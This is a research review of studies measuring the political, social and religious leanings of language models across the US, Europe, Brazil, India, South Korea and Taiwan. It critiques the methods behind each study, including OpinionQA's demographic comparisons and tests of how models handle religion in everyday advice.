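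Each measure has a weakness that may explain the difference. As with the votes in Congress, a model that votes inconsistently will probably appear near the middle of the map, even if it leans left. Agreement rates can show a lean in a model that has none, because a habit of voting "for", like the habit of voting "no" in the Swiss study, raises agreement with the parties that vote that way most often.

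Chen and colleagues also reworded the prompt. The smaller models changed some of their votes and the two GPT models changed few, but the overall pattern remained.

### Attaching a party's name to a motion

In a second experiment, the prompt named a party as the motion's proposer. The researchers attributed every motion to each party in turn, whoever had really proposed it, and compared the votes with those cast when no party was named. Their index for each party is the average change in support. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when no party is named and 540 when they are attributed to Vox, its index for Vox is −6%.

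Models' support for a motion fell most consistently when it was attributed to a right-wing party. The drop was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries, and for GPT-3.5 with the PVV and Vox. Increases in support were generally smaller and followed ideology less closely. Some models reacted the same way to all or nearly all parties in a country. Llama 2 7B became more supportive of motions from all the Spanish parties, while Mistral 7B became less supportive of motions from nearly all the Norwegian ones.

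This is better evidence of a lean than the agreement rates, because the motion's text stays the same and a habit of voting "for" cannot explain why one party's name lowers support more than another's. The drop in support need not reflect hostility to the party, since a vaguely worded motion on asylum may imply different policies depending on who proposes it. Members of parliament also take the proposer into account.

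The parliamentary results look more left-wing than the Swiss referendum results, in which most models agreed most with a centrist party. The two studies used different models, and the models in the Swiss study read a government summary, while those in the parliamentary study read only the proposal. Neither study can show which of these differences affected the results.

### Brazil, India and South Korea

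The labels left and right describe Brazilian voters poorly. Many combine conservative morals with support for an active state, and feelings about the Workers' Party shape votes more than consistent ideology does. In *Modelos de linguagem e viés político*, Freitas, Borges and Borges (2026) therefore compared models directly with the public. They took 22 questions from a national survey conducted after the 2022 election and asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 3 each question 50 times.

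In Brazil, the models' lean is mainly social. They were more liberal than the average Brazilian on abortion, religious teaching in schools and gay rights, and less punitive on crime. On the economy they were close to the public, and on average they were less favourable to two cash-transfer programmes, Bolsa Família and Auxílio Brasil. The economic finding is less certain than the social one because it rests on five questions rather than 12. The comparison also uses averages, which can hide disagreement among the public.

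IPS's *Artificial Intelligence Faces Charges of Left-Wing Political Bias* (2023) reported a study in which ChatGPT's answers favoured President Lula's Workers' Party. But Black Belt News Network reported that when someone asked ChatGPT for the best candidates for Brazil's 2026 election, it named two politicians on the right, Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema. The chatbots in that report ranked Lula between second and fifth. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that a chatbot's answers on policy may not predict which candidate it will favour.

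*Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a study that includes India, measured which parties models associate with good and bad conduct. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral chose the more plausible sentence from pairs that differed only in the party or leader named. On American parties, the models chose the Democrats for 600 positive statements and the Republicans for 48. For negative statements, they chose the Democrats for 43 and the Republicans for 580.

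The Indian results showed no such lean. The governing BJP, a Hindu nationalist party, received both the most positive and the most negative associations. Models linked its main rival, Congress, with rigging elections. Among leaders, the BJP's Atal Bihari Vajpayee had mostly positive associations, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had a balance of positive and negative ones, and both Gandhis on the list had mostly negative ones. If models simply applied their American preferences to India, Congress should have fared better than the BJP.

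The test may partly measure how well known a party or leader is. With only two American parties, any statement not matched to one goes to the other. India has more parties, and one that appears often in the training text could seem the more plausible subject of both praise and blame. The selection of American leaders was also uneven, since the three Republicans included Richard Nixon. Kumar and colleagues, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, treat an exact 50–50 split between positive and negative associations as a sign of systematic bias, but a model that always makes a choice will produce that split if half of the statements are positive.

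The evidence from South Korea is about how well models imitate voters. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, Kang (2026) used census and survey data to create 5,000 simulated voters and had a model choose a candidate as each one. With a plain prompt, 97% of the simulated moderates voted for progressive candidates. The share was 82% when the prompt gave only demographic details and 59% after Kang rewrote the prompt to reduce the bias.

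Errors of this size matter because about 48% of South Koreans are moderates, counting those who answer "don't know", while about 26% are progressive and 26% conservative. If everyone else votes for their own side, progressives win 73% of the total vote when 97% of moderates vote progressive, and 54% when 59% do. The 2022 presidential election was decided by 0.73 percentage points. Part of the improvement comes from the rewritten prompt itself, which stressed that moderates were equally likely to vote for either side.

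For South Korea's 2025 presidential race, Alibaba's Qwen3 was off by 11.8 points towards the progressives, while the Korean model EXAONE was off by 17.2 points towards the conservatives. Whatever its own lean, a model can also get an election wrong by underestimating regional loyalties. In simulations of parliamentary elections, each side got too few votes in its own stronghold. These regional loyalties are strong: in 2022, North Gyeongsang voted 72% conservative and South Jeolla 86% progressive.

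### Taiwan's status

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty, an issue that has little to do with left and right. It asked 17 models ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", in Chinese and English. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty, avoided phrases that assert Beijing's claim to the island, and did not dodge the question. The table gives the number of passes for eight of the models.

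| Model | Developer's country | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | United States | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 4 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2 | China | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | China | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | China | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0 | 0 |

The developer's country mattered much more than the language. In English, the ten American models averaged 8.8 passes and the six Chinese models 1.7. In Chinese, the averages were 8.1 and 2.5. A pass means agreement with one side of the dispute, so an answer that only described both governments' claims could fail. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored the answers, with a second reviewer for unclear cases. But a gap this wide is unlikely to depend on a few judgements.

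The evidence on language is weaker. Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias, but five of the 17 received the same verdict on every question in both languages, so at most 12 could have shown any. Only DeepSeek Chat's gap reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and it comes from four questions. The test Ko used is unreliable for so few cases, and an exact version gives p = 0.125.

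Several Chinese models did worse in English, which leads Ko to suspect that Chinese developers deliberately promote Beijing's position to English readers. But two of these models did worse by only one question, and MiniMax did better in English. Some of Qwen3 Max's failures were server errors, which suggests that a filter blocked the questions before they reached the model.

### Do models reflect the countries that made them?

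Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* that such differences are general. Their study covers 3,991 political figures and 19 models from the United States, China, Europe, Russia and the Middle East. It has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*.

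The researchers asked a model to describe a person, such as Edward Snowden, the way an ordinary user might ask, without asking for its opinion. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They repeated this in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported. They also gave the people 61 kinds of tag, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

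Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Models from Arab countries rated these figures lower, and Russian models were more favourable to figures who supported nationalisation or Russia. When Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English, the American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models gave higher ratings mainly to Chinese, Soviet, Russian and North Korean leaders.

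That last comparison changes both the language and the developer's country, so it cannot separate their effects. Other comparisons in the study suggest that both matter. The study also has each model rate its own text, which is a weakness because a model that treats praise of a leader as normal may rate it as neutral.

The phrase "the ideology of their creators" also goes further than the evidence, since the researchers knew where each company was based but did not measure what its staff believed. Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures and xAI's Grok the least, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models closer to Grok. Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes.

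Policy questionnaires give a different result. Barmettler found no detectable effect of the developer's country on models' answers to Swiss policy questions. *Large Means Left* found that DeepSeek R1 had the median lean among its models on the German Wahl-O-Mat, and concluded that cultural differences are unlikely to matter. One Chinese model is weak evidence for that, but Freitas and colleagues also found DeepSeek fairly close to the three American models on Brazilian issues.

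These findings are compatible because the tests cover different topics. Chinese developers have little reason to train their models to answer questions about minimum wages or rents differently from American models. But questions about Hong Kong activists or Taiwan concern the legitimacy of the Chinese state, and Chinese law restricts what AI services may say about it.

*Relative Bias* (2025) found that DeepSeek R1 differed significantly from a group of mostly Western models on questions sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions about sensitive American issues. A copy of R1 on Amazon's servers did not differ even on the Chinese questions, so at least part of the gap may come from how DeepSeek runs its own service. Similarly, DeepSeek's overall position in the Brazilian study was near the other models', but it partly disagreed that democracy is preferable to other forms of government, while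 the American models tended to agree.

The two kinds of study also use different baselines. Buyl and colleagues subtract the average rating for each tag, so their regional charts show only how groups of models differ. Suppose American models rate environmental campaigners 8 out of 10, Chinese models rate them 7, and the public would rate them 5. The charts would show the Chinese models as unfavourable to environmentalism, although both groups are more favourable than the public. Barmettler compares models with members of parliament, whose views differ so widely that a one-point gap between models would be hard to see.

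### How thin the evidence is

The evidence here for India, South Korea and Taiwan comes from one study each, and the Taiwanese study has only ten questions. Brazil is the only one of the four countries with a comparison between models' own answers and a representative survey of the public. Research on language has similar gaps. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) leaves non-Western languages to future work and warns that results might differ for Chinese or Arabic.

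*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) covers more than 50 countries and over 30 languages, including Amharic, Swahili and Balochi. It examines how a model's behaviour changes when the same political content appears in different languages. A difference between a model's Swahili and English answers would show that language affects the model's answers, but not which answer is closer to public opinion in Kenya or Tanzania. Finding that out would take national surveys like the one in Brazil.

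## Which Americans do models' answers resemble by age, education and religion?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 questions from national surveys with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The comparison covers age, education and religion as well as politics, with groups such as postgraduates, Catholics and people over 65. The paper's dataset, OpinionQA, is the main basis for the claim that models answer like educated, well-off and less religious people. All nine models are now obsolete, so the results describe models available around the end of 2022.

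### How OpinionQA compares a model with a group

The questions come from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, conducted between 2017 and 2021. Many have little to do with party politics, such as whether people trust their partner with money or worry about losing their job. OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs developed the models, of which four were base models and five had gone through post-training.

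To compare each model with the spread of answers in a survey, the researchers showed it a question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next piece of text. They left out the option of refusing and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%. If A then had a probability of 60%, they treated the model like a population in which 60% had chosen A.

They compared spreads of answers using the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one spread into the other. Moving everyone by one option counts as a distance of 1. The measure accounts for the order of the options, so if a whole group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "not at all".

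Here is an invented question about how much people trust scientists.

| Answer | Model | Public | Postgraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 60% | 20% | 35% |
| A fair amount | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Not too much | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Not at all | 0% | 20% | 10% |

To match the public's answers, 40% of the model's answers have to move from the first option to the second. The top two options still hold 90% of the model's answers, compared with 50% of the public's, so 40% have to move from the second option to the third. Finally, 20% have to move from the third to the fourth. The distance is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0.

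A model's representativeness on a question with *N* options is 1 − distance/(*N* − 1), and its overall score is the average across all questions. With four options the largest possible distance is 3, so this model, at a distance of 1 from the public, scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Its distance from the postgraduates is 0.55, which gives a score of 0.82. The postgraduates score 0.85 with the public.

### Small gaps between groups, a large misfit with all of them

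The table gives scores for davinci, a base model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and text-davinci-003, the newest of the company's tuned models in the study.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 0.790 | 0.700 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Family income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Family income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
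| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.694 |
| Agnostic | 0.767 | 0.716 |
| Attends services more than weekly | 0.784 | 0.689 |
| Never attends services | 0.782 | 0.700 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |

The base model's answers are closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes or little schooling, while the tuned model's are closest to those of liberals, postgraduates, the well-off and agnostics. Santurkar and colleagues note that the latter groups look rather like the workers OpenAI had paid to rate answers.

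The gaps are narrow, however. Text-davinci-003 scores 0.032 higher with postgraduates than with people who did not finish high school, which is about a tenth of the distance between neighbouring answers on a four-option question. Its answers are still 0.85 of an option away from those of postgraduates, the education group it resembles most. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was.

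OpenAI's tuned model, text-davinci-003, matches every group in the table, including liberals, less well than the untuned davinci does. Its match with liberals is even worse than davinci's match with any group. The drop in score from davinci to text-davinci-003 is about twice as large for very conservative people (0.111) as for liberals (0.053).

Santurkar and colleagues say that OpenAI's tuned models resemble educated, high-income Americans, but their tables show this clearly for only two of the four, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-001 matched all education groups about equally. Text-ada-001 was closer to conservatives than to liberals, and to people with little schooling than to postgraduates. AI21's tuned model was also closest to people with little schooling. Post-training alone therefore does not explain the pattern.

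The paper also lists people over 65, the widowed and frequent worshippers among the groups that all the models matched poorly, but its tables only partly support this. Base models score lower with people over 65 and with the widowed, but they match frequent worshippers at least as well as they match people who never attend services. By contrast, text-davinci-003 scores lower with frequent worshippers than with people who never attend, while its scores for the oldest and youngest adults differ by only 0.002.

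That small age difference depends on the order of the answer options. When the researchers shuffled the options, text-davinci-003 scored 0.690 with people under 30 and 0.673 with people over 65. *The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024), which used the World Values Survey, also found that models' values lean towards those of younger people, especially in comparison with the US population. The lean varied across the survey's 13 categories of question. Telling the model a person's age did little to reduce the mismatch.

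### Can a model with no opinion resemble a group?

In the invented example about scientists, suppose a second model gives each of the four answers a probability of 25%. It favors no answer, yet it scores 0.97 with the public. It also scores 0.85 with the postgraduates, higher than the first model's 0.82, even though the first model's answers, like theirs, lean toward trusting scientists. A group whose answers are spread evenly over the options will always appear close to a model that answers at random.

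In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey on matters such as sex, health insurance and income. Many models preferred whichever option was labelled A. Once the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. They argue that this accounts for much of what OpinionQA found.

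Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even spread than to the American population's answers. Even GPT-4, the best match, was closer to the population on only six of the 25 questions. An even spread is reasonable for a question such as "what is your sex?", which has no right answer for a model, so these questions alone would be weak evidence about opinions.

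Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the Pew questions. Answers were most evenly spread among people on low incomes, compared with other income groups, among moderates, compared with other ideological groups, and among Protestants and Catholics, compared with other religious groups. The base models in OpinionQA had seemed closest to these groups. Answers were least evenly spread among people over 65, compared with other age groups, and among the widowed, compared with people of other marital statuses. Both were among the groups that OpinionQA had singled out as poorly matched.

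For base models, this is a better explanation than low-income Americans having written much of the training text. It works less well for text-davinci-003, whose answers are far from evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that its shift towards liberal and educated people could come from the model's preference for certain answer letters. But shuffling the options breaks any link between a letter and a point of view. In OpinionQA's shuffled test, the gap between postgraduates and people who did not finish high school grew slightly, from 0.032 to 0.039.

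### One answer for a whole group

Text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option. It did this for approval of Joe Biden, for example, although some real Democrats did not approve of him. Concentrating the probability in this way lowers the model's scores with every group. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that puts all its probability on the majority's answer scores 0.60 with that group, while a model that splits its probability evenly scores 0.90.

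Santurkar and colleagues tested whether text-davinci-003 was reproducing some group's most common answer. They mathematically adjusted each ideological group's answers so that nearly everyone in it gave the most popular one, then repeated the comparison on contentious topics. The model's answers were close to the adjusted answers of liberals and moderates. A researcher who compared only majority answers would call the model highly representative of Democrats, even though it leaves out the views of Democrats who disagree with the majority.

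Different groups often have the same most common answer to a question. For a training experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues kept only the OpinionQA questions on which two contrasting groups had different majority answers. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. If they started from the full set of 1,498, the two education groups had the same majority answer on about nine questions in ten. A model that always gave the most popular answer would then match both groups' majorities most of the time, which helps explain why the gaps in the table are so small.

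### Different groups on different topics

The averages also combine topics on which a model resembles different groups. Santurkar and colleagues divided the questions into 23 topics and calculated the share of topics on which the group closest to a model overall was also the closest. Averaged over traits such as income, religion and ideology, this share ranged from 39% to 62% across models and was 58% for text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion. Only 12 questions were about religion, so this exception is less certain than the general pattern.

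Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) find in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* that a model's answers on each topic are strongly biased and vary too little, but that the direction of the bias changes at random from one topic to the next. If this is right, there is no general answer to which Americans a model resembles, and a study's result will depend heavily on the topics it covers. OpinionQA's wide range of topics gives it some protection, but its average may not describe the model's answers on any particular subject.

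Telling a model to answer as a member of a group does not remove the differences in how closely it matches each group. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with 22 groups and 500 questions on which the groups disagree. They wrote three kinds of persona prompt and kept whichever worked best on each question, which makes the method look more effective than it would be in ordinary use. Most models came closer to the group they were imitating, but by about the same amount for every group. With a persona prompt, text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 for liberals and 0.748 for conservatives.

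One reason may be that people seldom state their age, race or religion when they write. When a text does mention such an identity, the writer may well not belong to that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that a model told to adopt an identity is therefore likely to reproduce what others think of the group. They compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities and found that models can misportray groups and make their members sound too alike.

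### What is known about newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated OpinionQA's comparison of default answers by age, education or religion on models from 2025 or 2026. The claim that current models answer like educated and less religious Americans therefore rests largely on models that are about four years old. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) warns that many findings that models are representative come from tests of only a few demographic groups.

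Recent American studies mostly test whether models can stand in for survey respondents. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) simulates people of a given sex, race, education and religion and compares their views on abortion and immigration with responses to the 2020 election survey. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) does something similar with ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running national study, and also gives the model each person's party and political views. Because these studies test imitation, they don't show which Americans a model's answers resemble when it is told nothing about the user.

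The closest thing to an update is *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), which seems to measure how well models reproduce a named group's answers. By one of its two methods, five models averaged 85.1 for Americans under 30 and 82.7 for those over 65. Claude 3.5's age gap was only 0.4 points, but it scored 92.2 for postgraduates and 88.8 for people who did not finish high school. These figures hint that some of the old pattern remains in how well models know each group, but they are not evidence about the answers models give when no group is named.

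The newest models still have trouble imitating people. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study by Boelaert and colleagues with seven newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The prompts described people by country, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and asked about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in others. On average, the models' answers were fairly close to those of the groups described, with a median accuracy of 0.83 out of 1.

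Da Silva and colleagues checked whether the pairs of groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the models' answers. The median score was 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect correspondence and 0 none. Some models' answers varied between groups at least as much as the survey answers did, but the differences were between the wrong groups. The data come from several countries, so they do not show how well the models did with Americans.

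### Religion in everyday advice

Multiple-choice surveys cannot show whether a model brings up religion on its own. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday questions that did not mention religion, on matters such as grief, forgiveness, marriage and honesty. An AI judge checked each answer for any reference to religious ideas, practices or leaders, and gave full marks for even a passing mention. The models referred to religion in only 8.4% of their answers.

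The researchers also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to each question to refer to religion. The average response was around "maybe", the middle of a five-point scale. Religious people expected such references more often, but non-religious people also considered them moderately likely.

The 8.4% comes from 150 questions that Wingate and colleagues selected from an initial 343 for having the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and models' answers. This selection was bound to lower the models' average and raise the human one, so the figure is not an estimate of how often models mention religion in general. If models mentioned religion in 40% of their answers to the 193 discarded questions, for example, the figure for all 343 would be 26%.

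Selecting questions for mismatch also exaggerates the gap because each question had only 32 or 33 human ratings. A question that happened to get unusually religious raters was more likely to be selected. New raters would probably have lower expectations of the same 150 questions.

Even the 343 questions were far from a random sample of what people ask. Most of them, 205, came from real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers used AI models to search about 1.2 million possible questions for ones that would be hard to answer well without religion or spirituality, then made the final selection by hand. The other 138 came from Latter-day Saint materials, a Jewish non-profit organisation, and researchers at a Baptist and a Catholic university.

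Comparing all 343 questions avoids selecting for mismatch. Across them, people's expectations correlated only weakly with models' behaviour (0.257), so models do not reliably mention religion where people most expect it. But the human ratings hardly varied between types of question, so a strong correlation would have been hard to obtain.

There are also doubts about the scoring. In one answer printed in the paper, GPT-5.4 suggests that someone who regrets past mistakes consider talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others. The judge gave it zero, though under the rules any mention of a religious leader earns full marks. The paper also prints, as a failure, an answer to "How old is the universe?" that many readers would call complete. The model gave the scientific estimate of 13.8 billion years and left out creation narratives.

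Wingate and colleagues report that models are more likely to mention religion when a question is abstract, such as one about death or meaning, than when it concerns a practical problem such as grief or addiction. Their results section partly contradicts this, with higher scores for grief and happiness and lower ones for meaning and ethics. Until they resolve this contradiction, it is safer to rely on their finding that models mention religion at a low rate overall. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often than the other models.

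### Is a secular default neutral?

In informal trials before the study, Wingate and colleagues noticed that models often suggested talking to a friend, teacher or coach but rarely to a priest, pastor or imam. The models also suggested meditation but not prayer. This advice isn't hostile to religion, but a model that always recommends a therapist and never a rabbi steers millions of users away from religious sources of help that people use. Wingate and colleagues therefore argue that secularism is not necessarily neutral. Fisher and colleagues similarly argue that declining to take a side can itself favour one.

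However, a user who asks how to cope with a death has not asked for religious guidance. Someone who has left a strict church may find a suggestion to pray intrusive, and a believer may object to advice from another faith. Mentioning religion also requires choosing which one, and that choice would apply to users of every faith and none. Wingate and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably fear appearing to proselytise. They recommend mentioning religious support as one possibility, or asking whether the user would like that perspective.

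Their survey cannot settle how often a model should mention religion, because it measured what people would expect in a conversation "between two ordinary people", not what they expect or want from a chatbot. Someone may expect a neighbour to mention God but prefer that a chatbot did not. The approval test that Stray and colleagues propose would be more informative, since it could show whether religious and non-religious users both approve of an answer that lists a chaplain beside a counsellor.

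### Advice on joining or leaving a faith

A model can give advice in a secular manner without preferring unbelief. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested how 20 models respond to a user who has belonged to one religion all their life and now feels drawn to another. The requests covered every possible move between 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism, for a total of 182 per model. GPT-5.4 rated each response from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). On a sample of 28 responses, its ratings were within one point of the human consensus 88% of the time.

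None of the 20 models treated all faiths alike, which would have meant being as encouraging about joining each one as about leaving it. On average they favoured the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths, and were least favourable to Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds of a model encouraging someone to leave atheism were about twice the odds for leaving Catholicism.

Models tended to support people who wanted to become atheists or agnostics, but gave even more support to those who wanted to leave either group. Nearly all models discouraged people from joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged members to leave. Some of the encouragement to change may reflect agreement with the user, because every prompt expressed an attraction to the new faith. Unlike the others, Anthropic's models on average discouraged changes of any kind.

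These averages combine models that differed widely. Grok 4.20 treated the faiths most unequally and, unlike most of the other models, strongly favoured atheism and agnosticism. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it. For nine of the 14 affiliations, fewer than three-quarters of the models leaned the same way, for or against.

Israelsen and colleagues do not call every asymmetry a bias, because religions differ in what they demand of members and in how readily they accept converts. When a Jewish user was drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reply included a warning that former members report serious psychological harm from leaving. If the warning is accurate, a model that encouraged conversion equally in both directions would leave out useful information. But these differences between religions cannot explain why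 models differ on Buddhism, since they are the same whichever model a person asks.

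## Do the same social skews appear within other countries?

The European evidence is newer than the US evidence and compares models with far more people. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

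### Scoring a match person by person

Wightman and colleagues used 47 survey questions on values and opinions. Of these, 21 describe an imaginary person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and ask how much the respondent is like that person. The others cover topics such as trust, income differences, climate change, the European Union, gender equality and gay rights. The researchers asked each model each question 20 times in English, without a persona prompt, and used its most common answer.

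A person's score on a question is 1 − distance/*R*, where distance is the gap between the person's answer and the model's, and *R* is the number of answer options. If a person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A person's overall score is the average across questions, and a group's score is the average across its members.

The models' average scores with all respondents ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. To compare groups, the researchers subtracted each model's overall average from its score with the group, then averaged the differences over the ten models. A group at −0.03 is 0.03 further from the models than respondents in general. Countries are weighted roughly by sample size, not population, so Montenegro's 1,609 respondents affect the average almost as much as Britain's 1,684.

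### The educated and comfortable are closer

People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs gave answers closer to the models' than other people did. Similarity scores rose with education, with a noticeable jump between master's degrees and doctorates. Unemployed people and those who grew up with money troubles scored lower. The table gives the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups for four social traits and for country.

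| Trait | Closest to the models | Furthest from the models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Religious denomination | Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| Feeling about household income | Most comfortable | Least comfortable | 0.039 |
| Gender | Women | Men | 0.010 |
| Migration background | Western | Non-Western | 0.007 |

Muslims scored 0.035 below average, the lowest of any social group. Religious people generally scored lower than non-religious people, and Catholics lower than Protestants. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below average. Those with no interest in politics scored lower than those who followed it.

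These gaps are small. On a five-option question, the income gap is about a fifth of the distance between neighbouring answers, and the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is less than half that distance.

Some results don't fit the idea that models resemble city-dwellers who spend a lot of time online. People on farms or in the countryside scored highest of any area type, at 0.0145 above average. People who spent the most time on the internet and those who spent the least both scored relatively high. Wightman and colleagues suggest that heavy users may have written more of the training text, which would not explain the result for light users. Data on internet time were missing for 22.5% of respondents, possibly including many who never go online.

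### Separating country from social position

The social gaps in the table combine respondents from all 30 countries, so they could partly be gaps between countries. Suppose a model scores 0.68 with everyone in a rich country and 0.60 with everyone in a poor one. Suppose also that the two samples are the same size, and that 80% of people in the rich country and 20% in the poor one feel comfortable on their income. The model would then average 0.664 with comfortable people and 0.616 with the others. This gap of 0.048 is larger than the actual income gap in the table, even though income makes no difference within either country.

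Comparisons between religious groups are especially prone to this problem. Many of Europe's Protestants live in Scandinavia, where scores are high, while many Orthodox Christians live in Bulgaria, Serbia and other south-eastern countries, where scores tend to be lower.

Wightman and colleagues tested the reverse possibility, that countries differ only because they have different mixes of people. They reweighted respondents so that every country had roughly the same social make-up. For example, if graduates were 20% of a country's sample but 40% of the whole survey, each graduate there would get a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 0.75. The actual weights accounted for all the traits together.

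Reweighting reduced the spread of the country averages by only 1% to 15%, depending on the model. Sweden's higher score therefore does not seem to come mainly from its people being more educated or better off than Bulgaria's. The test is less convincing for religion, because the countries' religious make-up still differed noticeably after reweighting. Religion also had the widest gap of any social trait, so it may account for more of the difference between countries than the test suggests.

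The researchers then predicted each person's score from their country, from 15 social traits, or from both, and tested the predictions on people whose data they had set aside. For most models, country alone explained 15% to 22% of the variation in scores, about as much as all the social traits combined, or more. Country and traits together explained 28% to 43%.

Country and social traits together explained the least variation for DeepSeek V4, at 28%. Country alone explained at most 22% for that model, so social traits must have added at least about six percentage points. This is better evidence than the table that social skews exist within European countries. Allowing the effects of social traits to vary between countries improved the predictions only moderately, which suggests that the skews are broadly similar across Europe. But more than half of the variation remained unexplained for every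 model, so someone's country and social traits are a poor guide to how closely a model's answers match theirs.

How much country matters also depends on the questions. On the 21 questions about imaginary people, country explained much less of the variation for most models, although it remained important for Claude Opus 4.6. This makes sense if a country's politics and media affect its people's views on climate change or adoption by gay couples more than their desire for adventure. Researchers who asked only about personal values could reasonably conclude that social position matters more than nationality.

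Comparing Sweden with Bulgaria also exaggerates the importance of country, because the extremes of 30 countries will usually be further apart than those of a few income groups. Even so, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) also found larger differences between countries than between the subgroups of any other demographic variable it examined.

### Could the method have produced the gaps?

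A model that always chooses the middle option will match some groups better than others without sharing their values. On a five-point question, it scores 0.8 with someone who answers 2 or 4 and 0.6 with someone who answers 1 or 5. Groups whose members prefer the ends of the scale will therefore seem further from the model, whichever end they choose.

Wightman and colleagues simulated such a model and found that it could not reproduce the main pattern, though it might explain part of the result for some groups. The concern applies most to Mistral Large and one Claude Opus model, which often chose middle answers. The paper identifies the Claude model as Opus 4.7 in the main text but as Opus 4.6 in the appendix.

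Middle answers also make the models' overall scores misleading. If people's answers were spread evenly over five options, a model that always chose the middle would score 0.76, and one that always chose an extreme would score 0.60. Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 0.745, compared with 0.581 for GPT-5.5, but this does not show that Opus 4.7 shares Europeans' values more than GPT-5.5 does.

The researchers excluded eight of the survey's 53 items (some of the 47 questions came in several versions), including some of the most political, because at least one model refused to answer each of them all 20 times. The excluded items included questions about where respondents stand between left and right and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. The social gaps on those questions could be larger or smaller than on the rest. When Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' answers,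 including refusals, the overall scores changed considerably but the differences between groups remained stable.

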